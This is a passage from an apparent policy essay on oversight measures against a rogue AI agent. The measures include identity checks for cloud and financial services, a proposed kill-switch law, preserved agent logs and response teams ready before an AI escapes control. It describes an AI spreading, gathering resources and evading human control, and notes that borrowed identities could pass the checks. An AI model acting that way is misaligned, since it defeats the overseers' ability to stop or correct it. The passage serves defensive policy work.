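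Checks by cloud companies might do more, because the most useful record in the example was a server bill. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests strong identity checks, or proof that a customer is human, for cloud computing, online financial services and freelance work platforms. The aim is to stop a rogue AI from spreading and gathering resources, but the records would also help investigators. But millions of ordinary customers would have to identify themselves to rent a server, and people who lend their names could still pass the checks.

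None of these changes would find the third wallet, but it might appear in the agent's logs if someone has kept them. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill, would require companies to be able to shut their models down, report incidents and preserve forensic records, according to DW. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* also recommends preparing dedicated teams and resources before a malicious AI escapes human control. Such a team could agree in advance with FinCEN, cloud companies and stablecoin issuers on whom to call, which would cost little compared with building a new database.
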